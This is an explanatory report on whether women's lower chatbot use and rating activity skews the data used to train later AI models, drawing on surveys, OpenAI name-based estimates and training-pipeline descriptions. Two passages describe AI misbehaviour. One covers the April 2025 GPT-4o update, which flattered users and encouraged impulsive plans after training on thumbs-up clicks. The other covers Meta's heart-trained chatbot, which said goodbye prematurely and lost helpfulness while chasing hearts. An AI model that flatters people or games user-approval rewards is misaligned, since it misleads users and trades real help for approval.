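# Underrepresentation of women in chatbot user data and its effect on later AI models

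## What is the concern about women missing from chatbot data?

Chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer written or spoken requests in ordinary language. Developers record what users type and how they rate the answers, and use some of these records to train and test later versions. In most surveys, more men than women use chatbots, or men use them more often. Some researchers therefore expect later versions to handle men's requests better than women's and to suit men's tastes more closely. They also worry that women who get worse answers will use chatbots less, leaving developers with even less data from women.

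Interaction data is everything that a chatbot service records from its users, including their prompts (the requests they type), the conversations that follow, and their feedback. Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives on purpose, with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. Implicit feedback is satisfaction or dissatisfaction that a developer infers from behaviour, such as correcting the answer, rephrasing the question or coming back the next day. People who never use a chatbot supply none of this data, and those who try it once and leave because the answer was useless supply very little. The developer may not be able to tell such a visit from one in which the answer was fine.

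### How developers make a chatbot, and where users come in

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they feed a model very large amounts of text and have it guess each next word. OpenAI's public help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early guesses are close to random. The training program repeatedly makes slight changes to the numbers inside the model, called weights, and the guesses improve over millions of sentences.

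Much of the training text comes from the web. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a total of more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The company says it trained on user interactions but does not say how much of the total they make up. OpenAI also lists users as a source of training material, along with the public internet, outside partners, and its own trainers and researchers, but does not specify at which stages of training it uses material from users.

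Pre-training produces a model that can continue almost any text, and post-training turns that model into an assistant. OpenAI's post-training process, described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from ideal answers written by people or existing models. Users' chats can be useful at this stage because they show what people ask for. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out.

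The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and a training program scores them, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People cannot score every answer, so developers often build a second model, called a reward model, to do it. They train it on preference data, which are records of which answers people liked better, to predict how much people will like a new answer. If the preference data come from users, the reward model learns to predict those users' preferences, and its scores then shape how the chatbot answers everyone.

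A failed ChatGPT update in April 2025 gave the public a rare look at how user feedback enters training. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the clicks reached the chatbot through a reward model. The updated chatbot flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company's early assessment was that the clicks had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the effect of the clicks alone is unknown. Still, a major developer had given ordinary users' ratings enough weight in training to suspect that they contributed to the failure.

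Users also influence models during testing. OpenAI runs a candidate model on fixed sets of questions, has its own experts try it, checks it for dangerous behaviour, and finally gives it to a small number of users. In this last step, an A/B test, the company compares versions using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Users therefore help decide which model OpenAI releases, even if none of their chats were used to train it. In April 2025, users in the trial liked the flattering model, and OpenAI released it despite the doubts of some of its expert testers.

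### The claim and its four links

Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people with estimates of women's share of users on popular services. They found that women used generative AI less than men in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations, even when both had equal access to it. They warned that if the gap persists, it could start a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which developers train systems on data that "inadequately sample women's preferences and needs", widening the existing gaps in technology use and economic opportunity. They present this cycle as a prediction, and the evidence in their summary covers only who uses the systems.

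*Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023), an overview of the field, presents a slightly older and more general version of the idea. It argues that chatbots which learn from biased feedback will give more and more biased answers. It also argues that without feedback, a chatbot's biases may go uncorrected. This second problem may matter as much as the first for women who seldom use or rate chatbots, because developers don't find out when answers fail these women.

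The prediction of Otis and colleagues depends on four links:

1. Women use chatbots less than men do.
2. The difference carries over into the data that developers keep for training.
3. Training on that data changes models in ways that matter to women.
4. Women respond to worse service by using chatbots less.

Any of these can fail while the others hold.

Whether women use chatbots less than men depends partly on whether one counts people or messages. Park (2026), in *The Gender Gap in AI*, reported that American men and women had become equally likely to use chatbots, though men used them more often. Ethier (2026), in *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging*, gave usage figures of 47.8% for men and 39.3% for women, pooled from international studies. The number of messages probably matters more for training than the number of people. If a service had equal numbers of male and female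 users, and each man sent three messages for every two that each woman sent, women would supply only 40% of the messages, but a survey that counted only users would show no gap.

Whether a chat becomes training data depends on the developer's rules and the user's choices. OpenAI excludes business customers' data unless they opt in, so a gender gap in workplace use may never affect its training data. Individual users can opt out, but if they then rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, the entire conversation may still be used. Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions from people who give permission or send feedback. Women's share of the data will be smaller than their share of users if they opt out more often than men or rate answers less often, and larger if the reverse is true. Developers can also correct an imbalance deliberately. OpenAI mentions using synthetic data, which models generate,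 to fill in areas where real data are sparse or uneven.

A shortage of women in chatbot data would make later models serve women less well only if women and men ask different questions or prefer different answers. The Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that American men and women use chatbots for broadly similar reasons, and that search and work were the most common for both. Men were somewhat more likely to use them for search, work, entertainment and news, while women were slightly more likely to use them for emotional support or advice.

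That is some reason to doubt that the skew does much damage, but the survey's categories are coarse. A nurse and a programmer who both want help at work would give Pew the same answer but type very different things into a chatbot. People with the same request may also prefer different replies. Even if women send fewer requests than men, a very large dataset may still include enough of them for a model to learn to handle them well. It is harder to protect women's preferences this way. If a reward model gives each answer one score for everybody, and women and men disagree about an answer, the score will lean towards the group that supplied more of the ratings.

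For the gap to keep widening, worse answers would also have to drive women away, and women have other reasons to use chatbots less. *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?*, an October 2026 report from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, includes a survey of more than 5,000 American adults. Employed women were less likely than employed men to report training, mentoring or encouragement at work to use AI, and women in general trusted it less. If such reasons explain most of the gap, a somewhat worse chatbot may not widen it much. A woman whose employer expects her to use a chatbot will probably keep using it even if it serves her poorly. Women could then get worse service from one model after another without the gap widening, which would still be a harm, though a smaller one than Otis and colleagues had in mind.

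Institutions that describe a cycle of AI bias do not always mean one caused by women's underrepresentation in user data. *When AI Met Gender*, a 2026 King's College London report by Seo and Chung, describes a "self-reinforcing vicious cycle" in which AI absorbs bias from existing data and can amplify it. The report also discusses women's lower use of AI, which it attributes partly to lower self-assessed competence and a greater sense of the risks, and partly to the hours women spend on unpaid care. Its summary treats this lower use as a separate matter and does not link it to the cycle through user data, although it includes the question of "whose data and labour train the models". Evidence that AI amplifies bias in existing data does little to establish that women's lower use affects later models, or vice versa.

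### Stereotypes in text, and women in AI companies

Most public criticism of AI's treatment of women is about stereotypes. UN Geneva (2026), citing a warning from UN Women, reported that language models have repeatedly associated women with home, family and childcare and men with business and leadership. It also cited a study of 133 AI systems that found gender bias in 44% of them. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked GPT-4 to rank the likely diagnoses for a patient with shortness of breath. The correct diagnosis was a blood clot in the lung. GPT-4 ranked panic or anxiety disorder higher when the patient was a woman than when the patient was a man.

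Faults of this kind affect the people a model describes or judges, regardless of who is typing. A man who asked about his wife's breathing could get the same bad ranking. These faults come largely from what people have written about women, on the web and in medical and other records, and they could persist even if women sent half of all chats. The concern about interaction data is about what women ask for when they use chatbots, and whether developers have seen enough requests and ratings like theirs. The Gender Equity Policy Institute describes a feedback loop in which biased text from one model enters the training data of the next, but this can happen without a shortage of women among users.

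Another related concern is that few women build AI. The World Economic Forum (2025) estimated from LinkedIn profiles that women made up 29.4% of people who listed AI engineering skills in 2025, up from 23.5% in 2018. DevelopmentAid's *ILO warns generative AI threatens women's jobs at nearly twice the rate*, which covers a brief from the International Labour Organization, reported a similar share, around 30% of the global AI workforce, but almost no change since 2016. Developers choose what to reward and what to test, so it may well matter who they are. But a company could correct the imbalance among its developers without changing the one among its users, or the reverse.

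Staff and users overlap in a few places, because staff use the models too. Anthropic says it may train on data from its employees' use of unreleased models. OpenAI has in-house experts spend time with each new model and judge how it feels to use, a practice it calls "vibe checks". A shortage of women on staff would directly mean a shortage of women in this data and feedback.

In the Shorenstein Center's survey, both women and men said that AI development and AI-generated content represent men's needs and perspectives better than women's. The survey does not help separate these causes, because respondents could have been thinking of the web text, the workforce, the users or all three. Their impressions also do not measure how well a chatbot answers women.

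### People outside the two categories

Nearly all data on chatbot use sort people into men and women, so non-binary users mostly can't be identified in them. A developer who relies on these data could balance women and men exactly and still not know how well the model serves anyone else.

*Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) is an exception. Its researchers asked women, men and non-binary people about ChatGPT's responses, and the non-binary participants described them as condescending and stereotypical. Women in the study also noticed that ChatGPT often dwelt on gender identity when a prompt concerned a non-binary person. Participants guessed that the reasons included the scarcity of online material about non-binary identities and biased portrayals in the media. Those guesses concern the text that models learn from in pre-training, and the study does not show whether more chats and ratings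 from non-binary users would have improved the answers.

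## How much of chatbot use comes from women today?

In the first year and a half after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, women accounted for well under half of chatbot use. Otis and colleagues used estimates from Similarweb, which measures website and app traffic. Women made up 42% of visitors to ChatGPT's website, 42.4% of visitors to Perplexity, an AI search service, and 31.2% of visitors to Claude's website. These figures are monthly averages for November 2022 to May 2024, according to DrWebDomain's *The Large Gender Gap in Who Uses AI* (2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article. eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* reports that women's share of ChatGPT phone app downloads was lower, at 27.2% worldwide and 25.2% in the United States.

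Otis and colleagues also pooled surveys and found that, across 12 studies, women's odds of using generative AI were 22% lower than men's. Odds are the number of users divided by the number of non-users, so if half of men used it, about 44% of women would have. In Kenya, they gave women and men the same chance to use the technology, and women still used it less.

*Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI Over Time*, a 2026 update by three of the same researchers, Cranney, Delecourt and Koning, combines 76 sources from more than 100 countries. It is the source of the rates Ethier reports, 47.8% for men and 39.3% for women, which come from about 319,000 respondents in studies that covered both sexes. Men's rate was 22% higher than women's. The 2024 figure is also 22%, but this is a coincidence, because that figure compares odds rather than rates. Women's odds in the 2026 data were 29%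 lower than men's. This does not necessarily mean the gap grew, since the two papers drew on different sets of studies.

The 22% figure also combines old and new surveys. The relative gap has narrowed, but it has stalled at about 16% since early 2025. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, a 22% gap would make women 45% of users and a 16% gap would make them 46%, so the survey data alone put women at slightly under half. Cranney and colleagues also looked at web traffic to the ten most-visited AI tools and found that women spent less time on them than men, and that the gap was widening for the most advanced products.

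### ChatGPT's figures from first names

The gender mix of ChatGPT's users has changed much more than these surveys suggest. OpenAI does not collect users' gender, so its researchers infer it from first names. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the period from the service's launch to July 2025. In early 2023, roughly 80% of weekly users had typically male names, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Among users whose names the researchers could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

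Women's share has stayed above half. The share of users with feminine names was still growing in the first quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). By June, these users accounted for most usage worldwide, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says more women than men now use ChatGPT* estimates that nearly half a billion women use ChatGPT regularly.

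Some of these figures count messages as well as users, which makes them more useful for judging training data. OpenAI samples 100,000 messages a month for its public Signals dataset. The dataset's guide defines the monthly gender figure as the fraction of messages from people with typically masculine or feminine first names. So, based on first names, women now send about half of the messages on individual ChatGPT plans, or slightly more.

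The sample is so large that chance would rarely move the result by more than half a percentage point, even if OpenAI could classify only half the names. Inferring gender from names is a bigger source of doubt. OpenAI counts a name only if more than 95% of the people who have it are of one gender, which excludes names such as Robin. It also omits countries from its comparisons when it can't classify at least half of their active users. If men more often have ambiguous names, or more often sign up under invented ones, the series overstates women's share. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* cautions that names can indicate broad trends but are not a scientifically accurate measure of use by gender.

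Other evidence suggests that the error is not large. In a Pew Research Center survey of Americans in February 2026, 44% of men and 44% of women said they used ChatGPT. The name method's estimates of women's share were not unusually high in the early period either. It put women at 37% of users in January 2024, up from lower shares over the previous year, whereas Similarweb put them at an average of 42% of website visitors from 2022 to 2024. Part of that difference may come from the phone app, since men made most of the downloads at the time.

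The Signals data cover roughly the users whose conversations OpenAI can train on. OpenAI (2026) leaves out users who give their age as under 18, those who have opted out of having their data used for training, and business accounts, which OpenAI excludes from training by default. The more serious omission is Codex, the company's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use for this reason. If most Codex users are men, women supply a smaller share of OpenAI's total interaction data than of ChatGPT messages.

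Women's share of use is near half worldwide, but it also varies widely between countries. Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia are among the countries where users with feminine names most clearly send more messages than users with masculine names. Users with masculine names have the largest lead in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that a measurable gap remains in India but has begun to narrow. A developer could therefore have many messages from Brazilian women and very few from Pakistani women, even if women and men sent equal numbers of messages overall.

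### Other chatbots, and how often people use them

ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot in the United States, but it is not typical of the others. Park reports that 50% of men and 47% of women said they ever used chatbots, up from 39% and 28% in 2024. The newer figures come from a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. Respondents belonged to the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing group of survey participants, and the results represent the whole adult population.

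Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had ever used one. In 2026 it asked about using chatbots now. Someone who had tried one once and given up could have said yes in 2024 but might say no in 2026. Still, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 3, and the change in wording is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

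The table gives Pew's results for each product. The last column is calculated from them, assuming equal numbers of men and women in the population.

| Chatbot | Men who use it | Women who use it | Women's share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini (Google) | 29% | 20% | 41% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 22% | 13% | 37% |
| Meta AI | 13% | 15% | 54% |
| Grok (xAI) | 11% | 4% | 27% |
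| Claude (Anthropic) | 9% | 4% | 31% |
| Character.ai | 4% | 2% | 33% |

The last column is approximate for the smaller services because Pew rounds to whole percentages. Claude's true figure could be anywhere from 27% to 35%. That is still close to Similarweb's worldwide estimate of 31.2% for Claude's website up to May 2024, although Pew's data covers only Americans. Claude apparently still has a male majority, as ChatGPT did early on but no longer does.

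A developer can only collect chats from people who use its own products. If the concern about underrepresentation of women is right, it should therefore apply more to Grok and Claude than to ChatGPT, and hardly at all to Meta AI. An average across all chatbots would not describe any of these companies' data very well.

In Pew's survey, 27% of men and 20% of women said they used chatbots every day. The Shorenstein Center used desktop browsing records from the National Internet Observatory instead of self-reports. Women and men did not differ significantly in whether they had ever used AI, but among users, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on AI tools and women spent 2.9%.

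Desktop browsing records leave out phone use, and it is hard to tell whether this makes the gender gap look larger or smaller than it is. Women may do more of their chatting on phones, in which case the records exaggerate the gap. Early download figures for ChatGPT's app suggest the opposite, but they date from 2024 or earlier, and downloads are a weak measure of how much people use an app.

### Why the figures disagree

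Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers count people or activity. In Pew's survey, the relative gap is 6% among people who ever use chatbots and 35% among daily users. In the Shorenstein Center's browsing records, the relative gap in the share of time spent on chatbots is 59%. The gap in who has ever used a chatbot will also tend to shrink as nearly everyone tries one, even if men continue to use them much more.

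The studies also differ in scope. Cranney and colleagues pooled studies of generative AI as a whole from over 100 countries, while OpenAI's series covers only ChatGPT and Pew's survey covers only one country. Women can be half of ChatGPT's users worldwide but a minority of its users in many countries, and a minority of users of other tools.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) used interviews with workers in 35 European countries in 2024 and found that men's rate of use at work was 4.1 percentage points higher than women's. Demographic differences did not explain the gap, which was 4.3 points after the researchers adjusted for them. It came mainly from the jobs most exposed to generative AI, in which the technology could help with or take over many of the tasks. If those women's work requests are missing from chatbot data, the data are short of the kinds of work for which people could use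 chatbots most. But the interviews are old, and the paper cites later work by Bick and colleagues that found much smaller differences across countries by late 2025. It also raises the possibility that European women were adopting the technology later than men.

People's reports of their AI use can also differ from their actual use. In the Shorenstein Center's survey, women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI, but the browsing records showed no significant difference. Women may underreport their use, or men may overreport theirs. There may also be a real difference that the browsing sample was too small to detect.

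Traffic estimates don't depend on self-report, but they have other errors. Similarweb observes only some visitors and estimates the rest from a panel and other data. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* notes that this may bias figures for individual countries and that smaller places are difficult to estimate. Counts of visits to chatbot websites also exclude AI inside other software and requests that programs send directly to a model. OpenAI has to guess who sent the messages it counts. Pew knows who its respondents are, but relies on their memories of how often they use a chatbot.

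### Why women use chatbots less

Researchers disagree about the main reason for the gap. In 2024, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, found that self-reported knowledge of generative AI accounted for almost two-thirds of it and trust for the rest, according to The Star's *Why are women less likely to use AI?* (2024). Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt*, conclude that the primary cause is how women and men see AI's social and ethical consequences, rather than access or capability. Pew's results fit both accounts, since 48% of men and 38% of women had heard a lot about chatbots, while 29% of men and 17% of women expected AI to affect them positively over the next 20 years. However, differences in knowledge are hard to interpret as a cause, because people who rarely use a chatbot will know less about it as a result.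 In Italy, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found a gap that remained after all statistical controls and was larger among older people. The researchers suggest that people learn new technology largely by exploring it in their own time, which many older women have lacked, and they cite evidence that female students avoid generative AI for fear of seeming to cheat. A German study on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform also found an unexplained gap of 8% after allowing for age, education, income, work, skills and attitudes. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, the gap should shrink as chatbots become ordinary, which Cranney and colleagues expect to happen in part. Moral objections and a lack of free time may last longer.

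### From users to data

To estimate how much data women supply, one has to multiply the number of users by how much each of them does. Let *W* and *M* be the numbers of women and men who use a service, and let *a* and *b* be the average activity of each woman and each man. Women's share of the activity is then

*Wa* / (*Wa* + *Mb*).

If a service has equal numbers of women and men, *W* and *M* cancel out, and women's share of use depends only on how active each group is. The Shorenstein Center's browsing figures give a share of 2.9 / (2.9 + 4.6), or 39%. On that estimate, women produce 63 minutes of AI use for every 100 minutes that men produce.

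This calculation assumes that women and men spend the same total time browsing. To make up the difference, women who use AI would have to browse about 1.6 times as long as men who use it. The calculation also uses time as a proxy for data, but the two are only loosely related. In ten minutes, one person may send a single prompt and read a long answer, while another may send a dozen short prompts.

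Pew's figures for daily use give a somewhat higher result. If the population contains equal numbers of men and women, women make up 20 / (20 + 27), or 43%, of daily users. Women's share of the data would be the same only if daily users sent nearly all messages and the women among them sent as many on average as the men, and neither is certain. Pew also found that 27% of women and 23% of men use chatbots but not every day, and their messages would raise women's share. The share would be lower if men who use chatbots daily send more messages a day than women who do.

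For ChatGPT, OpenAI's count of messages is better evidence than either sum, and it puts women's share at about half or more. This figure and the 39% could both be right, because the browsing records cover a range of AI tools on American desktops, while OpenAI counts messages worldwide, including those from phones. Women in the United States might still send fewer ChatGPT messages than men, with women in countries such as Brazil making up the difference.

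Where women are also a minority of users, their lower activity reduces their share of the data further. Suppose that Claude has four American women users for every nine men, as Pew found, and that their activity differs as much as it did in the browsing records. Women would then supply (4 × 2.9) / (4 × 2.9 + 9 × 4.6), or 22%, of the activity. The same calculation gives 30% for Gemini. These figures are illustrative, because the browsing records cover AI tools in general, and activity may differ less between men and women who choose Claude than between men and women who use any AI tool. But if the activity gap held for Claude, a developer that looked only at the share of users who were women would estimate that 31% of its data came from women, when the correct figure was 22%.

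## How do users' chats and ratings reach training, and whose are they?

Women may send half of a chatbot's messages and still supply much more or much less than half of its training data. Some users opt out, some have accounts whose chats the developer doesn't use for training, and very few rate an answer.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford, is the broadest study of companies' rules on training. The researchers read 28 policies, help pages and notices from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. This conclusion involves some guesswork, because several companies state only that they may do so. Amazon's written policies do not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, and their table lists Amazon's practice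 as unspecified. The policies date from May 2025, except for a later change at Anthropic that the study includes.

### Which chats the companies can use

On ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, opting out of training excludes only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Users can also open a Temporary Chat, which OpenAI says it does not train on. By default, the company also does not train on data from business customers, its Edu plan, or requests that outside software sends to its models.

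Anthropic used to train on people's chats with Claude only if they had explicitly agreed. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) replaced this with a setting that new users choose at sign-up and that existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Anthropic presents the setting as a choice, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls the new system opt-out, as do King and colleagues. The setting covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, including sessions with the coding tool Claude Code on those accounts, but not Claude for Work, Government or Education.

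At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, rating an answer can bring a chat into training even if the user has refused permission. A safety flag can also override a refusal, and the company may use flagged chats to get better at detecting misuse, according to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training*. Anthropic says incognito chats stay out of training even when the user has allowed it.

In their reading of the May 2025 policies, King and colleagues write that neither Google nor Meta offered an obvious way to opt out, but their table lists one for Google. Google said it would train on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Meta also reserved the right to train on posts, photos and captions from its other products, though not on private messages. A woman who has never opened Meta AI can therefore supply Meta with training data. Her posts may teach a model something about how she writes,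 but they contain no requests to a chatbot and no ratings of its answers.

Companies usually leave business customers' chats out of training. This may raise women's share of the remaining chats, since more men than women said they used generative AI at work in the 2024 European interviews. The effect is hard to estimate because many people may use personal accounts for work.

Privacy policies also don't list everything companies train on. King and colleagues found that only Anthropic's and Google's policies explicitly listed user feedback as training data. Yet OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, and Meta's researchers published a method for training on users' heart emojis in July 2025. In its account of the update, OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave the clicks or describe the people who made them.

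### How Meta trained a chatbot on hearts

Meta's researchers did publish such weights. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3, Meta's language model, on the hearts people leave on Meta AI's answers. Developers usually rely on trained annotators, but the researchers argued that annotators' judgements may not match what ordinary users want.

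The researchers first chose a signal by comparing hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with whether new users were still active in their second week. Users who hearted a 10-percentage-point larger share of answers on their first day had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up clicks. The researchers chose hearts, although users have to press and hold an answer to leave one and only about 0.1% of answers get one.

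The next step was a reward model. The researchers assembled a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and a label of 1 if the answer got a heart or 0 if it did not. A random million would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so they added more hearted answers until these made up 10% of the examples. A small version of Llama then learned to estimate

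*P*(heart | conversation, answer),

the probability that a user will heart an answer, given the conversation so far.

A user who likes an answer but leaves no heart gives it the same label, zero, as a user who hates it. People who never leave hearts therefore appear in the data as if no answer had ever pleased them. If women and men were equally satisfied but one group left hearts more often, the reward model would learn to favour the kinds of answer that group receives.

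During training, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and a reward model scored them. The training program then made the chatbot more likely to give the highest-scoring answer, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Users' hearts were one of three sources of reward. The other two were a helpfulness model with a weight of 0.7, trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers, and a safety model with a weight of 0.3. The researchers trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight on hearts: 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, hearts had less than half the weight of annotators' judgements of helpfulness. The weights are only a rough guide to influence, because the scores may be on different scales and each reward model had its own set of prompts.

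Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three chatbots and collected at least a million prompts for each. The chatbot with no heart training got about 1,000 hearts per million answers. The one with a weight of 0.1 got about 1,097, or 9.7% more, and the one with a weight of 0.3 got about 1,280, or 28% more. The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to almost 19%.

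The heart-trained chatbots were more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and the chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. Its average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.28. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the researchers considered it useful mainly for tone and style. If one group left most of the hearts, training on them would probably affect a chatbot's style more than its knowledge.

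Han and colleagues split their results by what people used the chatbot for, but not by gender or any other user trait. In the training data, hearts clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. The largest gains in the live test came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Women may well leave as many of these hearts as men, or more. In Pew's survey, women were slightly more likely than men to use Meta AI and to use chatbots for emotional support, but there seem to be no public figures on who leaves hearts.

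The skew towards certain kinds of chat is much better established. Someone who gets a working spreadsheet formula and leaves without reacting contributes almost nothing to this reward, while someone who thanks the chatbot after a long talk about a break-up may contribute a lot. Women who use chatbots mainly for practical tasks could therefore be poorly represented even if women gave most of the heart reactions.

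### Who opts out and who rates answers

A little arithmetic shows which of these filters could matter most. Suppose that women and men send equal numbers of messages. Let *p* be the fraction of women's messages that pass a filter and *q* the fraction of men's. Women's share of what remains is

*p* / (*p* + *q*).

Opting out cannot change women's share of the training messages very much, because most people leave the setting alone and their messages stay in. So few answers are rated that a small gap between women's and men's rating rates can change women's share of the ratings a great deal, in either direction. To illustrate with invented rates, if women and men sent equal numbers of messages, and people who had opted out sent 30% of women's and 20% of men's, women's share would fall from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8), or 47%. If instead women rated 0.4% of the answers they received and men rated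 0.8%, women would supply only a third of the ratings.

There seem to be no published figures on whether women opt out more often than men or rate fewer answers. The Shorenstein Center found in its survey that women trust AI less than men do, which might lead more women to opt out. But King and colleagues point out that people rarely read privacy policies and often misunderstand them, so perhaps few users of either sex change the setting.

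Ratings are rare. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 professional developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 120 of their 6,300 conversations. If each conversation had one user, at most about 120 developers rated anything, so at least two thirds never did. The researchers had excluded anyone who made ten or fewer requests, so these were fairly regular users.

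People who rate answers also differ from those who don't, or at least rate unusual conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 user-rated Claude interactions in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers. They warn that because users choose whether to rate a chat, rated chats differ from ordinary traffic and may include too many that went badly. Signs of vulnerability became more common in the rated chats between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether people had changed or different people had started rating.

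Anthropic also keeps rated chats longer. When a user clicks thumbs up or down, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years, according to its page *Is my data used for training*. It normally keeps chats for 30 days if the user has refused permission for training. People who rate will therefore account for a growing share of the chats it holds from users who refused.

Anthropic separates ratings from user and customer IDs before using the ratings. King and colleagues report that Microsoft told users it removes names and other identifying details from chats before training. Both practices protect privacy, but they make it harder for a developer to check whether most of its data came from men. The developer would have to count users by gender before removing the identifiers, or guess their gender from the text.

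Developers can collect far more implicit feedback than ratings. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of developers' follow-up prompts, and it labeled about 8% of turns as showing satisfaction or frustration, mostly frustration. People who checked a sample of the labels agreed with 75% of them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used a broader definition that includes corrections, rephrased requests and requests for clarification. In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained such feedback.

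But implicit feedback comes from people who keep talking. A third of the conversations in Google's logs contained a single prompt, so the researchers could learn nothing about satisfaction from them. If women more often ask one question and leave, they will be underrepresented in implicit feedback too, but neither study compared women with men. Implicit feedback is also noisy. Liu and colleagues found that some people praised a model for going along with requests it should have refused. When the team trained models on the content of users' complaints, the models improved on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

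### Who is in the public datasets

Outsiders can inspect some public collections, but not the companies' own. The largest reported gender imbalance comes from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project from 2023 in which people wrote prompts, wrote answers as if they were the chatbot, and ranked each other's work. They produced more than 161,000 messages and 461,000 quality ratings. In a survey of contributors, 89.1% of respondents said they were male, and the median age was 26.

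Only 270 people answered that survey, which the organisers announced on the project's Discord channel, so the result probably describes active members better than occasional ones. This skew matters less when judging the data, because a small number of heavy contributors supplied a large part of it. But the contributors were volunteers who wanted to help build an open chatbot, so their gender mix is poor evidence about the customers of a commercial one, especially in 2026.

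Two larger collections of real chats did not record gender. For *WildChat* (2024), researchers offered free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. They hosted the service on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, and concluded that most users probably came from the IT community. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations from a website for trying out language models, and its compilers describe most visitors as hobbyists and researchers. Visitors did not register, so nobody could infer their gender from account names, the method OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Men probably wrote most of the prompts in both collections, given how few women work in AI, but this is a guess based on the sites' audiences.

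Both collections describe early users, but researchers still rely on them. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) draws 37,845 conversations from the latest release of WildChat, which runs to July 2025. Each conversation's record includes a country, a state and a scrambled internet address, but not the user's sex or age. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cautions that WildChat's users are not representative of ChatGPT's and that heavy users dominate. Some may have come because their country had banned ChatGPT, or because they wanted to write things that other services forbid. The LMSYS researchers encouraged others to train models on their data, so a shortage of women in it could affect models from developers who have no users of their own.

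Some organisers deliberately don't record users' gender. The French government runs a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and *compar:IA* (2026) explains that the site requires no account and asks for no personal details, to protect privacy and attract more participants. As a result, nobody can reweight the votes to match the French population. The site may publish any prompt, so people are reluctant to enter confidential questions, and health, law and office work are scarce in the data.

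Researchers who recruit their own participants can ask them their gender. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which includes the annotator's gender for about 98% of its 90,256 conversations. Researchers can also ask the users behind ordinary chats through data donation, in which users export their chat histories and give them to researchers. Researchers have used this method in four countries.

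### Paid raters

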